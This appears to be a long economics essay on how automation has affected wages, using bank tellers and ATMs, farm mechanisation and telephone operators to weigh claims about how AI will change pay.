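The narrow spread of tellers' pay is further evidence against a large reward for skill. In 2025 a teller at the ninetieth percentile earned only 15 percent more than the median teller. If skill at relationship banking were worth a lot to a bank and the bank shared the gains with its tellers, the best tellers should earn much more than ordinary ones. However, the most successful tellers may have moved into other jobs, which would remove them from the figures.

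### The same technology, different pay

Drawing on interviews in 1997, 1998 and 1999, Hunter and colleagues attribute the different fortunes of tellers at two banks to managers' choices. But the banks may also have differed in their local labour markets and customers, which could explain part of the gap. Hunter and colleagues also found that restructuring and new technology raised the earnings of college-educated staff.

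A study of a single bank removes some of those differences. For *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), Autor, Levy and Murnane visited a large American bank, which they call Cabot Bank. In 1994 the bank began photographing cheques as they passed through a sorting machine and using software to read the amounts. The images went to two departments in the same building. Neither employed tellers, but most of the clerks upstairs were women with high-school diplomas, like many tellers.

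Before the change, the downstairs clerks who processed deposits all did the same job, that of proof-machine operator. They removed the staples, typed in the amount of each cheque and tracked down errors. The software took over the typing for cheques it could read, which made up 57 percent of the total by 1999, and managers split the remaining work into three narrow jobs. Upstairs, clerks dealt with the roughly 3 percent of cheques that caused problems, such as overdrafts and requests to stop payment. Before the change, each clerk handled one type of problem and spent much of the day searching through boxes for the right piece of paper. Managers asked the clerks what annoyed them, then made each one responsible for every problem on a set of accounts.

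| Department | Staff for the same workload | Hourly pay, in 1998 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits (downstairs), 1988 | 67 | $10.03 |
| Deposits (downstairs), 1998 | 53 | $9.51 for removing staples, $11.00 for finding errors, up to $13.50 for the fastest typists |
| Problem cheques (upstairs), 1993–94 | 650 | $10.64 |
| Problem cheques (upstairs), after the change | 470 | $13.50 |

Downstairs, average pay rose by between 2 and 12 percent over ten years, depending on how much the typists earned in bonuses. Upstairs, it appears to have risen by 27 percent in about five years, from $10.64 to $13.50 an hour. That percentage is too high, because the starting figure covers only the four fifths of clerks in the lower job category, while the later figure covers everyone. If the other fifth had earned $15 an hour, the average would have started at $11.51 and risen by 17 percent.

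Even so, upstairs clerks did much better. The bank had trained them to handle every kind of problem, competing banks wanted people with that training, and managers decided it would be prudent to pay them more. Managers also began to recruit college graduates, but this was not the only reason pay rose, since most existing clerks moved up a pay grade. About two thirds of the productivity gain came from reorganising the work, which the department did before the cameras arrived.

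The upstairs clerks got a raise, but their department's wage bill fell 8 percent, from $6,916 an hour before the change to $6,345 after it. These figures are the number of staff multiplied by hourly pay, and the true fall was larger because the first figure understates earlier pay. Cabot Bank cut 180 positions without layoffs because about 30 percent of the clerks left every year.

Autor and colleagues doubt that managers had as much freedom downstairs. Images made it easy to pass a cheque from one worker to another, which favoured narrow jobs, and the equipment vendor supplied a standard template for them. Upstairs, several problems often involved the same customer, so it helped to have one person deal with all of them. Other banks bought the same equipment but kept the upstairs jobs narrow, so the technology did not determine the choice. Knowledge at Wharton's *Information Technology How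 It Affects Work Practices and Wages* describes a similar study, in which Hunter and a co-author compared customer service representatives at two banks. Wages tended to be higher where the new systems let staff make decisions that managers used to make.

By this standard, most tellers resembled the clerks downstairs. Banks left them with fewer kinds of transactions to handle and had someone else make the decisions.

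### The early mobile-banking years

Between 2010 and 2019, tellers' real pay rose by less than 1 percent, while the median for all full-time workers rose by nearly 5 percent. In 2025 dollars, the tellers' median fell from $720 in 2010 to about $685 in 2013, recovered to about $750 in 2017, and then slipped again.

The National Employment Law Project (NELP), which campaigns for higher minimum wages, drew attention to the first half. It found that tellers' real wages fell by 3.4 percent between 2009 and 2014, and used the figure to argue for a $15 minimum hourly wage in banking. The calculation is sound. NELP used the employer survey and adjusted for inflation with the main CPI, and the household survey shows a similar fall of 3.7 percent over the same years.

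However, most other workers lost ground too. A month later, NELP's *Occupational Wage Declines Since the Great Recession* (2015) reported an average fall of 4.0 percent across all occupations. Among occupations paying about $11 to $15 an hour, as teller jobs did, the average fall was 4.7 percent, and customer service representatives lost 7.4 percent. In the household survey, pay for all full-time workers fell 3.0 percent, slightly less than for tellers. These differences are too small to rely on, because the employer survey pools three years of samples and was not designed for comparisons over time. Tellers' losses in those years were part of a general slump in wages, and mobile banking does not seem to have added much to them.

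NELP's evidence on the level of pay is stronger than its evidence on the trend. Almost three quarters of tellers earned less than $15 an hour, and 31 percent of tellers' families used a public programme such as Medicaid or food stamps, compared with 25 percent for the workforce as a whole. The 31 percent estimate comes from *The Public Cost of Low-Wage Jobs in the Banking Industry* (Allegretto, Jacobs and colleagues, 2014), which includes tellers who worked as little as ten hours a week.

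The number of full-time tellers in the household survey fell by about a third between 2010 and 2020, yet their relative wage stayed at around 65 percent. The one-occupation model predicts this when mobility is high. People can easily move into the job, which requires only a high-school diploma and brief training, and out of it to other customer-service work. A bank that paid much less than a call centre would lose its tellers, and one that paid much more would have plenty of applicants. Hunter said that call centres' starting wages in Tampa and San Antonio had climbed to $11 or $12 an hour by 1999, when the median full-time teller nationally earned about $9.

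### What relationship bankers earn

The branch workers most likely to have gained from the shift to advice and sales are those whom banks hired specifically for that work. In the early 2010s banks began advertising for "relationship bankers" and "universal bankers", who are expected to know about loans and sell the bank's products. These jobs paid nearly $70,000 a year when they first appeared, but the median is now around $52,000, according to Kiernan's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, an article from the Burning Glass Institute, which analyses job advertisements.

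Kiernan does not state whether the figures are adjusted for inflation. Prices rose by about 37 percent between 2012 and 2024. If the $70,000 is unadjusted, it was worth about $96,000 at 2024 prices, and real pay has fallen by 46 percent. If Kiernan had already converted it to recent prices, banks originally advertised about $51,000, and the advertised figure has hardly changed in a decade. The second reading is more plausible, because the median customer service representative in a bank earned about $33,000 in 2014, and it is hard to believe that banks were offering more than twice as much for a somewhat more demanding job in the same branch.

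On either reading, advertised real pay fell by at least a quarter. This may not mean that any individual's salary fell, though. Banks may have used the new titles at first for experienced salespeople and later for anyone who could both open an account and cash a cheque, in which case advertised pay fell because banks were seeking different workers. That would still weaken the optimists' case, because relationship banking would have become an ordinary branch job with ordinary pay.

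These jobs pay roughly $9,000 a year more than a teller's, on the latest figures. When a bank gives its best teller a raise and the title of universal banker, she is no longer counted as a teller, and the median pay of those who remain can fall. The loss of junior teller jobs can have the opposite effect, raising the median.

### Why pay rose after 2019

Bank tellers' median pay rose by 14 percent in real terms between 2019 and 2025. In 2025 dollars, it rose from about $725 in 2019 to $795 in 2020 and $825 in 2021, fell to $760 in 2023, and returned to $825 in 2025.

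Tellers' real pay was falling in 2022 and 2023, when the labour market was tightest. This timing fits poorly with the popular explanation that a shortage of workers forced banks to pay more. Over those two years tellers' median pay rose by less than 4 percent before inflation, while the median for all full-time workers rose by 12 percent. Banks did report competition for staff. Crowe's *Bank salaries increase but so does competition for talent*, which summarises a consulting firm's survey, puts the increase in teller pay from 2022 to 2023 at between 2.4 and 9 percent, depending on the level of the job. Prices rose by about 4 percent that year, so real pay still fell for some of those tellers.

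The jump in pay in 2020 and 2021, when the number of full-time tellers dropped sharply, seems to come at least partly from a change in the mix of tellers, because banks may mainly have stopped hiring beginners. According to Kiernan, job advertisements for tellers have dropped by almost two thirds since 2010, so the remaining tellers are probably more experienced.

As a rough upper limit, the loss of junior jobs could account for a little over half of the 15 percent rise in tellers' real pay between 2010 and 2025. The number of full-time tellers fell by 45 percent over those years. If every lost job had come from the bottom of the pay scale, the new median teller would previously have stood at about the seventy-second percentile. In the 2025 pay distribution, a teller at that percentile earns about 9 percent more than the median.

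The loss of part-time jobs explains even less. It cannot affect the household figures, and it could have only a small effect on the employer survey. In 1980 full-time bank staff typically earned 5 to 15 percent more per hour than part-timers in the same job and city. About 27 percent of tellers worked part-time in 2010, so losing all of those jobs would have raised average hourly pay by 1 to 4 percent. Part-timers' disadvantage was larger than the wage gap, because most banks in 1980 did not give them health insurance or a pension.

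More schooling does not explain much of the increase either. Kiernan finds that 83 percent of tellers have no bachelor's degree, and Data USA counts 37,804 tellers in 2024 whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree, about 15 percent of the total. If no teller had a degree in 2000 and having one adds 30 percent to pay, the growth in graduates would have raised average pay by about 5 percent over 25 years, a fifth of the actual increase.

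Comparing tellers with other workers is more informative. NELP's figures for May 2014 and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for May 2025 both come from the employer survey and give median hourly pay for several similar jobs.

| Occupation | 2014, in 2025 dollars | 2025 | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tellers | $16.81 | $20.69 | +23% |
| Cashiers | $12.36 | $15.81 | +28% |
| Receptionists | $17.38 | $18.27 | +5% |
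| Customer service representatives | $20.26 | $21.52 | +6% |
| Bookkeeping clerks | $23.63 | $24.36 | +3% |
| All occupations | $23.09 | $24.51 | +6% |

Tellers gained almost four times as much as the median for all occupations. The survey's limits apply here too, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be an artefact. Cashiers gained even more, and a move into advising customers is not a plausible reason for their gain. The obvious reasons are rising minimum wages and competition for low-paid workers, which probably helped tellers as well.

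They can't be the whole explanation, because receptionists started out earning only slightly more than tellers and gained just 5 percent. Something raised pay in banks in particular, possibly the banks' own minimum wages. Amalgamated Bank announced in 2015, in HuffPost's *Bank Tellers Deserve $15 an Hour, Too*, that it was paying every teller, clerk and janitor at least $15 an hour. That was worth about $20.40 in 2025 dollars, so the median teller in 2025 earned slightly more than the campaigners had demanded ten years earlier.

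Similar policies at a few of the largest banks could move the national median, though one bank's policy could not. About 96 percent of tellers work for banks, credit unions and related firms, while receptionists work in clinics, hotels and offices with no common employer. In 2025 the lowest-paid tenth of tellers earned less than $16.52 an hour, the median was $20.69, and the top tenth began at $23.88. This pattern would be consistent with a large group of tellers on a minimum of around $20 and smaller banks paying less. Other pay policies could also produce it, and the size of the effect remains a guess without figures for each employer.

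Pay had also begun to rise before the pandemic. American Banker's undated article *Believe it or not, bank tellers are seeing fatter paychecks* reports that tellers' median base pay rose by 6.2 percent in a year to $28,870, while loan officers' fell by 5.3 percent. The pay level suggests that this happened around 2016 or 2017, when the household survey shows similar growth for tellers. The rise was unexpected because loan officers bring in business and tellers mostly do not. For the same reason, a higher value on sales skills is an unlikely cause. Voluntary minimum wages and competition from other low-wage employers are much better explanations.

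### Tellers who left

These series show what tellers earned in 2000 and in 2025, but they don't track individual workers. Hardly any of the people who were tellers in 2000 were probably still tellers in 2025, and none of the series includes what the others earned after they left.

Kiernan's analysis of career histories comes closest, but it mostly describes tellers who succeeded. It finds that 64 percent of tellers are promoted within three years, though often only to senior teller. Most promotions add about $6,750 a year. Tellers promoted into a different occupation earn roughly $68,000 on average, but only 4 percent of tellers move into higher-paying roles such as loan officer, and most of the occupations tellers commonly move into usually require a degree. Averages for promoted tellers also leave out anyone who spent six months out of work after their branch closed.

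Banks may have dismissed fewer tellers than the fall in jobs suggests. If tellers left as often as the clerks at Cabot Bank did, branches could have cut teller jobs for years by not replacing people who left. Much of the loss would then have fallen on people who never became tellers. Someone leaving school who became a cashier because the local bank had stopped hiring would earn about $10,000 a year less than a teller at 2025 wages. One who went into customer service would earn about $1,700 more than a teller.

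## What the two cases can say about AI and wages

People now use the teller story mostly in arguments about AI, and they have drawn opposite conclusions from it. In June 2011, according to Conversable Economist, President Obama cited the ATM as an example of businesses becoming more efficient with fewer workers. In March 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance cited it as an example of technology making workers more valuable. Obama's example was better timed, since banks had been cutting teller jobs for about four years when he spoke, though the financial crisis was probably more to blame than ATMs.

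### Arguments from the teller story

Vance (2025), in *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit*, told a technology-industry audience that people worry too much about AI replacing jobs. He said the ATM had made tellers more productive, and that more people now work in customer service in finance than when the machine arrived and are "making more money than they were in the 1970s". In a later answer, transcribed by Gigafact, he said there are more tellers and they earn higher wages.

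The claim about the number of tellers is true in some surveys and false in others. The claim about pay is true before adjusting for inflation. After adjusting, the typical teller today earns about what a big-city teller earned in 1973, though more than in 1980.

Vance's argument also holds only if ATMs caused the increase in tellers' real wages. The record doesn't support that, because more than half of the gain since 2000 came after 2019, when the machines had been in place for decades.

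He also called cheap labour a drug that keeps companies from innovating, and said it is good when they have to innovate without it. The farm evidence supports the claim that scarce labour encourages innovation, since growers mechanised faster after the bracero programme ended and after the 1927 flood drove Black workers away. But wages rose no faster in the states that lost braceros than in the states that had never had any, so there is little reason to expect that workers will get a raise as a result.

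In *What Bank ATMs Teach Us About AI*, Stephen Moore (2026), a former economic adviser to President Trump, repeats Bessen's account of cheaper branches and relationship banking. He adds that studies show tellers' pay rose as their work changed, but doesn't name any. He also writes that bank employees' pay rose while teller jobs declined. That could be true of bank employees in general but not of tellers, since banks often gave the selling to other staff. The story is good news about AI and pay only if banks shared the gains with tellers. There is no sign that they did, since tellers' relative wage changed little, if at all, between 1980 and 2000.

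Moore concludes that American workers' advantage has come from getting machines before the rest of the world. Farming partly supports this. Early adopters of a new seed or machine earned more until their competitors caught up, and a country that exports its crops can gain in the same way. But the extra income went to farm owners. Hired farm workers were no better paid relative to factory workers in 1970 than in the 1920s.

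Oks draws a more careful lesson, that automating tasks within an existing job displaces fewer people than reorganising the work does. His example fits only partly, because banks also cut staff in branches that stayed open. Cotton is a better example, because growers kept many of their workers until machines had replaced hand picking and chemicals had replaced hand weeding. The telephone industry fits too. In a separate study of why AT&T took nearly a century to automate its switchboards, Feigenbaum and Gross found that the operators' work was tied to almost everything else the company did. AT&T could begin automating only after adapting the business and the new equipment to each other.

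This lesson is about jobs, though, and is little help in predicting pay. Tellers' relative wage held steady in the 2010s while banks cut teller jobs. If people can easily move to similar work elsewhere, even a drastic reorganisation may leave pay in the occupation almost unchanged.

Adam Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, uses the same distinction to argue that AI is still closer to the ATM phase than to the mobile-banking phase. The share of bank customers who called branches their main way of banking fell from 36 percent in 2007 to 9 percent in 2025, and he thinks AI has not yet changed how people work and buy as much as that. His evidence is that employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has generally grown at least as fast as in other occupations. Layoffs are low, and hiring has slowed in most fields, not just the exposed ones. Pizzolato (2026), in *Are fears of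 AI taking jobs overblown?*, reports that Tania Babina, a finance professor, sees no systematic evidence of AI taking jobs, although the heads of the payments companies Block and Bolt have linked layoffs to it.

Even if they are right about employment so far, Schickling's comparison is reassuring only if the ATM phase is a good guide to what comes next, and for tellers it wasn't. Teller jobs were still growing in 2007, just before their long decline, so correctly describing that year as the ATM phase would have given no warning of the losses.

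Schickling also makes an exception for occupations with a very narrow set of activities, such as switchboard operation. Picking cotton was at least as narrow, so the exception covers much of the farm case. The cash machine is a weaker comparison for AI agents, which can carry out many steps of a project on their own, than for a chatbot that drafts one letter at a time.

### Whether customers will want more

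None of these arguments explains why automation adds jobs in one period and removes them in another. Bessen's explanation, which he also gives for cotton cloth, is that demand is gradually satisfied, so further price cuts bring in fewer new customers.

A made-up example shows why employment rises and then falls. A town has 1,000 households, and each will buy one winter coat if the price is low enough. Labour is the only cost, and workers earn $20 an hour. Productivity doubles from each row to the next.

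| Hours of work per coat | Price | Coats sold | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $80 | 50 | 200 |
| 2 | $40 | 300 | 600 |
| 1 | $20 | 700 | 700 |
| ½ | $10 | 950 | 475 |
| ¼ | $5 | 1,000 | 250 |

Employment grows as long as halving the price more than doubles sales. That holds for the first two price cuts. The next cut raises sales by only about a third, but each coat takes half as much work as before, so the town needs fewer coat makers. In the one-occupation model, pay rises and falls with employment. Technology that improves at a steady rate can therefore help coat makers in one decade and hurt them in the next.

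American cotton weaving went through both halves of this path, but neither of the two main cases clearly shows the rising half. Demand for food was already inelastic when tractors arrived, and the number of urban bank branches grew too little to make up for the fall in staff per branch. Nineteenth-century cotton weaving is therefore a better precedent than bank tellers for the view that AI will raise pay by expanding demand.

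Bessen also tested whether computers had reduced employment, using data on how many workers in each American occupation used them. An occupation with average computer use grew by 1.7 percent a year more than it otherwise would have. But it grew more slowly when other occupations in the same industry used computers, as when graphic designers took over typesetters' work. With both effects included, average computer use was associated with extra growth of only 0.45 percent a year. Bessen warns that computers may not have caused this extra growth.

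That small average included large shifts between workers. Low-wage occupations tended to lose jobs while high-wage ones gained them, and pay became more unequal within the occupations that used computers most. Bessen concluded that computers were not yet causing net job losses but might do so later, as looms eventually did.

If AI makes a product cheaper to produce, how much more of it people buy probably depends on the product. Companies might buy far more custom software if it cost a tenth as much, but a household needs only one tax return a year. Sales also depend on whether sellers cut their prices. If a law firm uses AI to draft contracts in half the time and charges the same fee, its clients have no reason to order more contracts.

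### Which tasks the machine takes

Demand alone can't predict pay, because automation also changes who is able to do the job. Accounting clerks' pay rose when software took over their simpler tasks, and inventory clerks' pay fell when it took over their harder ones. Autor and Thompson compared government descriptions of the tasks in 303 occupations in 1977 and 2018 to find out how general this pattern was.

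They counted a task as expert if its description used words that are rare in everyday English but common in one field, such as plumbing or ornithology. They then used software to match tasks with similar meanings at the two dates, and counted any task without a match as removed or added. File clerks, for example, had stopped operating keypunch machines and begun entering data into computer systems. The average expertise required rose for proofreaders, who lost mainly simple tasks, and fell for dispatchers, who lost harder ones.

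When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by 18 percent. Separately, a 10 percent increase in the number of an occupation's tasks went with a pay rise of about 3 percent, but occupations that lost tasks did not generally see pay fall. So counting how many of a job's tasks AI can do, as many forecasts have done, is a poor way to predict what the job will pay.

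Most jobs changed by much less than one standard deviation, however. Required expertise rose fastest in clerical work, by about 0.03 standard deviations a decade. At 18 percent per standard deviation, that would have raised clerical pay by only about 2 percent over the whole 38 years, though some clerical jobs changed far more than the average. In farming and mining, required expertise fell slightly, but pay rose by about 8 percent a decade, compared with 6 percent for all workers. Expertise helps explain why pay in similar jobs diverged, but other factors determined most of the change in farm pay.

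Tellers don't fit either pattern neatly, because neither their pay nor their numbers changed much while banks were installing ATMs. If counting cash was the simple part of the job and advising customers was the expert part, the machines should have raised tellers' pay and reduced their numbers. Perhaps they didn't because most tellers never got much of the expert work.

This research also weakens Schickling's case. When a machine takes over the expert tasks, employment can grow while pay falls, as happened with inventory clerks. Steady or growing employment in the occupations most exposed to AI therefore does not rule out falling pay. Checking whether pay has fallen would require pay figures, which Schickling does not give.

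Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, add that automation can have opposite effects on the same occupation at different times. Software at companies such as Amazon first took over tracking and record-keeping in warehouses and left people the simple physical work. Amazon now aims to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots, and the remaining jobs could be fewer, more technical and better paid.

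Their theory assumes that people keep doing whatever tasks the machine can't. This was a fairly safe assumption with earlier computers, because programmers had to write explicit rules, and nobody can write the rules for recognising a friend's face in a baby photograph. AI learns from examples, so it can take on tasks that people know how to do but can't explain. A paralegal might get a raise when AI takes over the filing, and lose it when a later model can do the legal research. The evidence from 1977 to 2018 can't show how often that will happen, since it comes almost entirely from machines that couldn't learn from examples.

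### Whether there is somewhere better to go

People who left American farms after 1940 mostly entered an economy where employers wanted their labour, but farm horses had no other work to go to. In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses and suggested that machines might reduce people's role in production as tractors had reduced the horse's.

Suppose a horse eats $100 of feed a year and does $150 of work. If a cheaper tractor reduces the value of that work to $80, the farmer stops replacing horses that die. The horse can't compete by working for less, because it needs the $100 of feed to live. In these terms, Leontief's worry is that people's work could also become worth less than it costs them to live.

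The usual reply to Leontief is that people, unlike horses, own assets, vote and can retrain. This is true, but assets and votes protect incomes rather than wages. Rising land prices and federal farm payments helped families who owned land but did little for sharecroppers. California's tomato pickers, many of them Mexican citizens who couldn't vote in American elections, got no compensation. The reply could therefore be right about living standards in general even if Leontief was right about wages. It is weakest for people who own little and have little political influence.

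Retraining can raise wages only if there is still work that people do better or more cheaply than machines. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models this mathematically. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially any task a person can. In the model, tasks vary in complexity and machines gradually take over more of them. Automation raises wages at first, because the economy becomes more productive, but beyond a certain point it lowers them, because too little work is left for people. Investment in machines and buildings pushes wages up by making labour relatively scarce again, so the path of wages depends on how fast investment proceeds relative to automation.

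In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, whether wages rise or collapse depends on how many very complex tasks there are. If complexity has an upper limit, machines eventually do everything and wages collapse, no matter how much people save and invest. If it has no limit, wages rise for ever as long as enough complex tasks remain, but eventually collapse if too few do. The paper also describes a version in which a shrinking group of superstars earns more and more while automation devalues most people's work.

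Farm machinery and ATMs both arrived when people still had many other tasks to move to. The two cases fit the early, favourable part of this model, in which wages rise with automation. But they would look the same whether the turning point was ten years away or would never come, so a long history of rising wages is weaker evidence against Leontief than it seems.

There is better evidence that new work has paid well so far. *MIT Stone Center's What makes new work different from more work?* summarises research by Autor and three co-authors, who found that new kinds of work pay a premium because few people yet have the expertise. Factories built during the Second World War seem to have moved local workers into such better-paid jobs. This fits the farm record, since better jobs drew people away from the fields most strongly during the war. It also suggests that governments can help to create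 such jobs.

However, the people who get the new jobs are often not the people who lost the old ones. Autor and Thompson point out that displaced factory workers rarely became programmers. They also note that British working-class living standards took about five decades to start rising during the Industrial Revolution. Someone who lost a trade at 30 might not have lived to see the improvement.

### Choosing the case, and the telephone operators

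Anyone can support a view about AI by choosing a past technology whose outcome fits it. People know the teller story because teller jobs lasted surprisingly long, but ending it in 2007 leads to a different conclusion from continuing it to 2023. People don't cite elevator operators as reassurance, because those jobs disappeared. It is fairer to choose a case because the automation was large and its dates are clear, before looking at what happened to the workers.

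Telephone operation meets that standard well. In 1920 it was one of the most common jobs for American women, and AT&T was the country's largest employer. By 1940 the company had replaced operators with mechanical switching in more than half of its network. It usually converted a smaller city all at once, often years before or after similar cities. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in 1924, while Lowell, ten miles away, got them in 1939.

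Feigenbaum and Gross used these differences to compare 261 smaller cities that converted by 1940 with more than 2,500 that did not. The number of young operators fell by 50 to 80 percent as soon as a city converted. About 2 percent of jobs held by young, white, American-born women disappeared. Because operators often stayed only briefly, the loss may have removed a possible first job for as many as 10 to 15 percent of the age groups most affected.

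To follow the operators themselves, they linked women across censuses using family trees from the genealogy site FamilySearch, which record changes of name at marriage. They then compared each operator with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhood, and compared cities that had converted with cities that had not. Ten years later, operators in the converted cities were:

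- 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone operators still, a reduction of about a third.
- 7 points less likely to be working at all, if they had been over 25 at the start.
- About 10 points more likely to have moved down to a lower-paying occupation, among those still working.

The average pay of the occupations they held was also 5 to 6 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. The census didn't ask about earnings until 1940, so this figure is based on what women in each occupation typically earned and doesn't include pay cuts within the same occupation. More direct evidence comes from a government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were back with the telephone company, 33 had jobs in other industries, and 27 were in neither group. Many had been unemployed for a time and then earned less than before.

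Younger women who entered the job market after the change did much better, with almost exactly the same employment rate as in cities that had not converted. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in secretarial work rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurant work by 0.8. Secretaries earned about as much as operators, but restaurant workers earned less. The youngest, aged 16 to 20, moved mostly into restaurants, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2 percent.

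Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that actual wages were lower in converted cities in 1939. But they had wage data for only one year and few cities that had converted at the right time, so they couldn't rule out wages being 10 percent higher or lower. The study is much stronger evidence that later generations found work than that the work paid as well.

Most of the growth in secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for young women whom the telephone company no longer hired. Cheaper telephone calls don't explain the new jobs either, because AT&T generally raised its rates when a city converted to dialling, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. Bessen's account of tellers, in which automation lowers costs and customers then buy more, therefore can't explain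 the recovery.

That depended on employers having enough business to hire them. In the cities where the Great Depression was most severe, young women's employment did fall after the switchboards closed. Whether AI automates jobs during a recession may therefore matter as much as the technology itself. Feigenbaum and Gross expect most modern automation to be slower than a switchboard conversion, which would give young people more time to choose other careers. That assumption is risky given how quickly AI has improved since they wrote that in 2024, and even slow automation would do little for a 50-year-old who has already spent decades learning the job.
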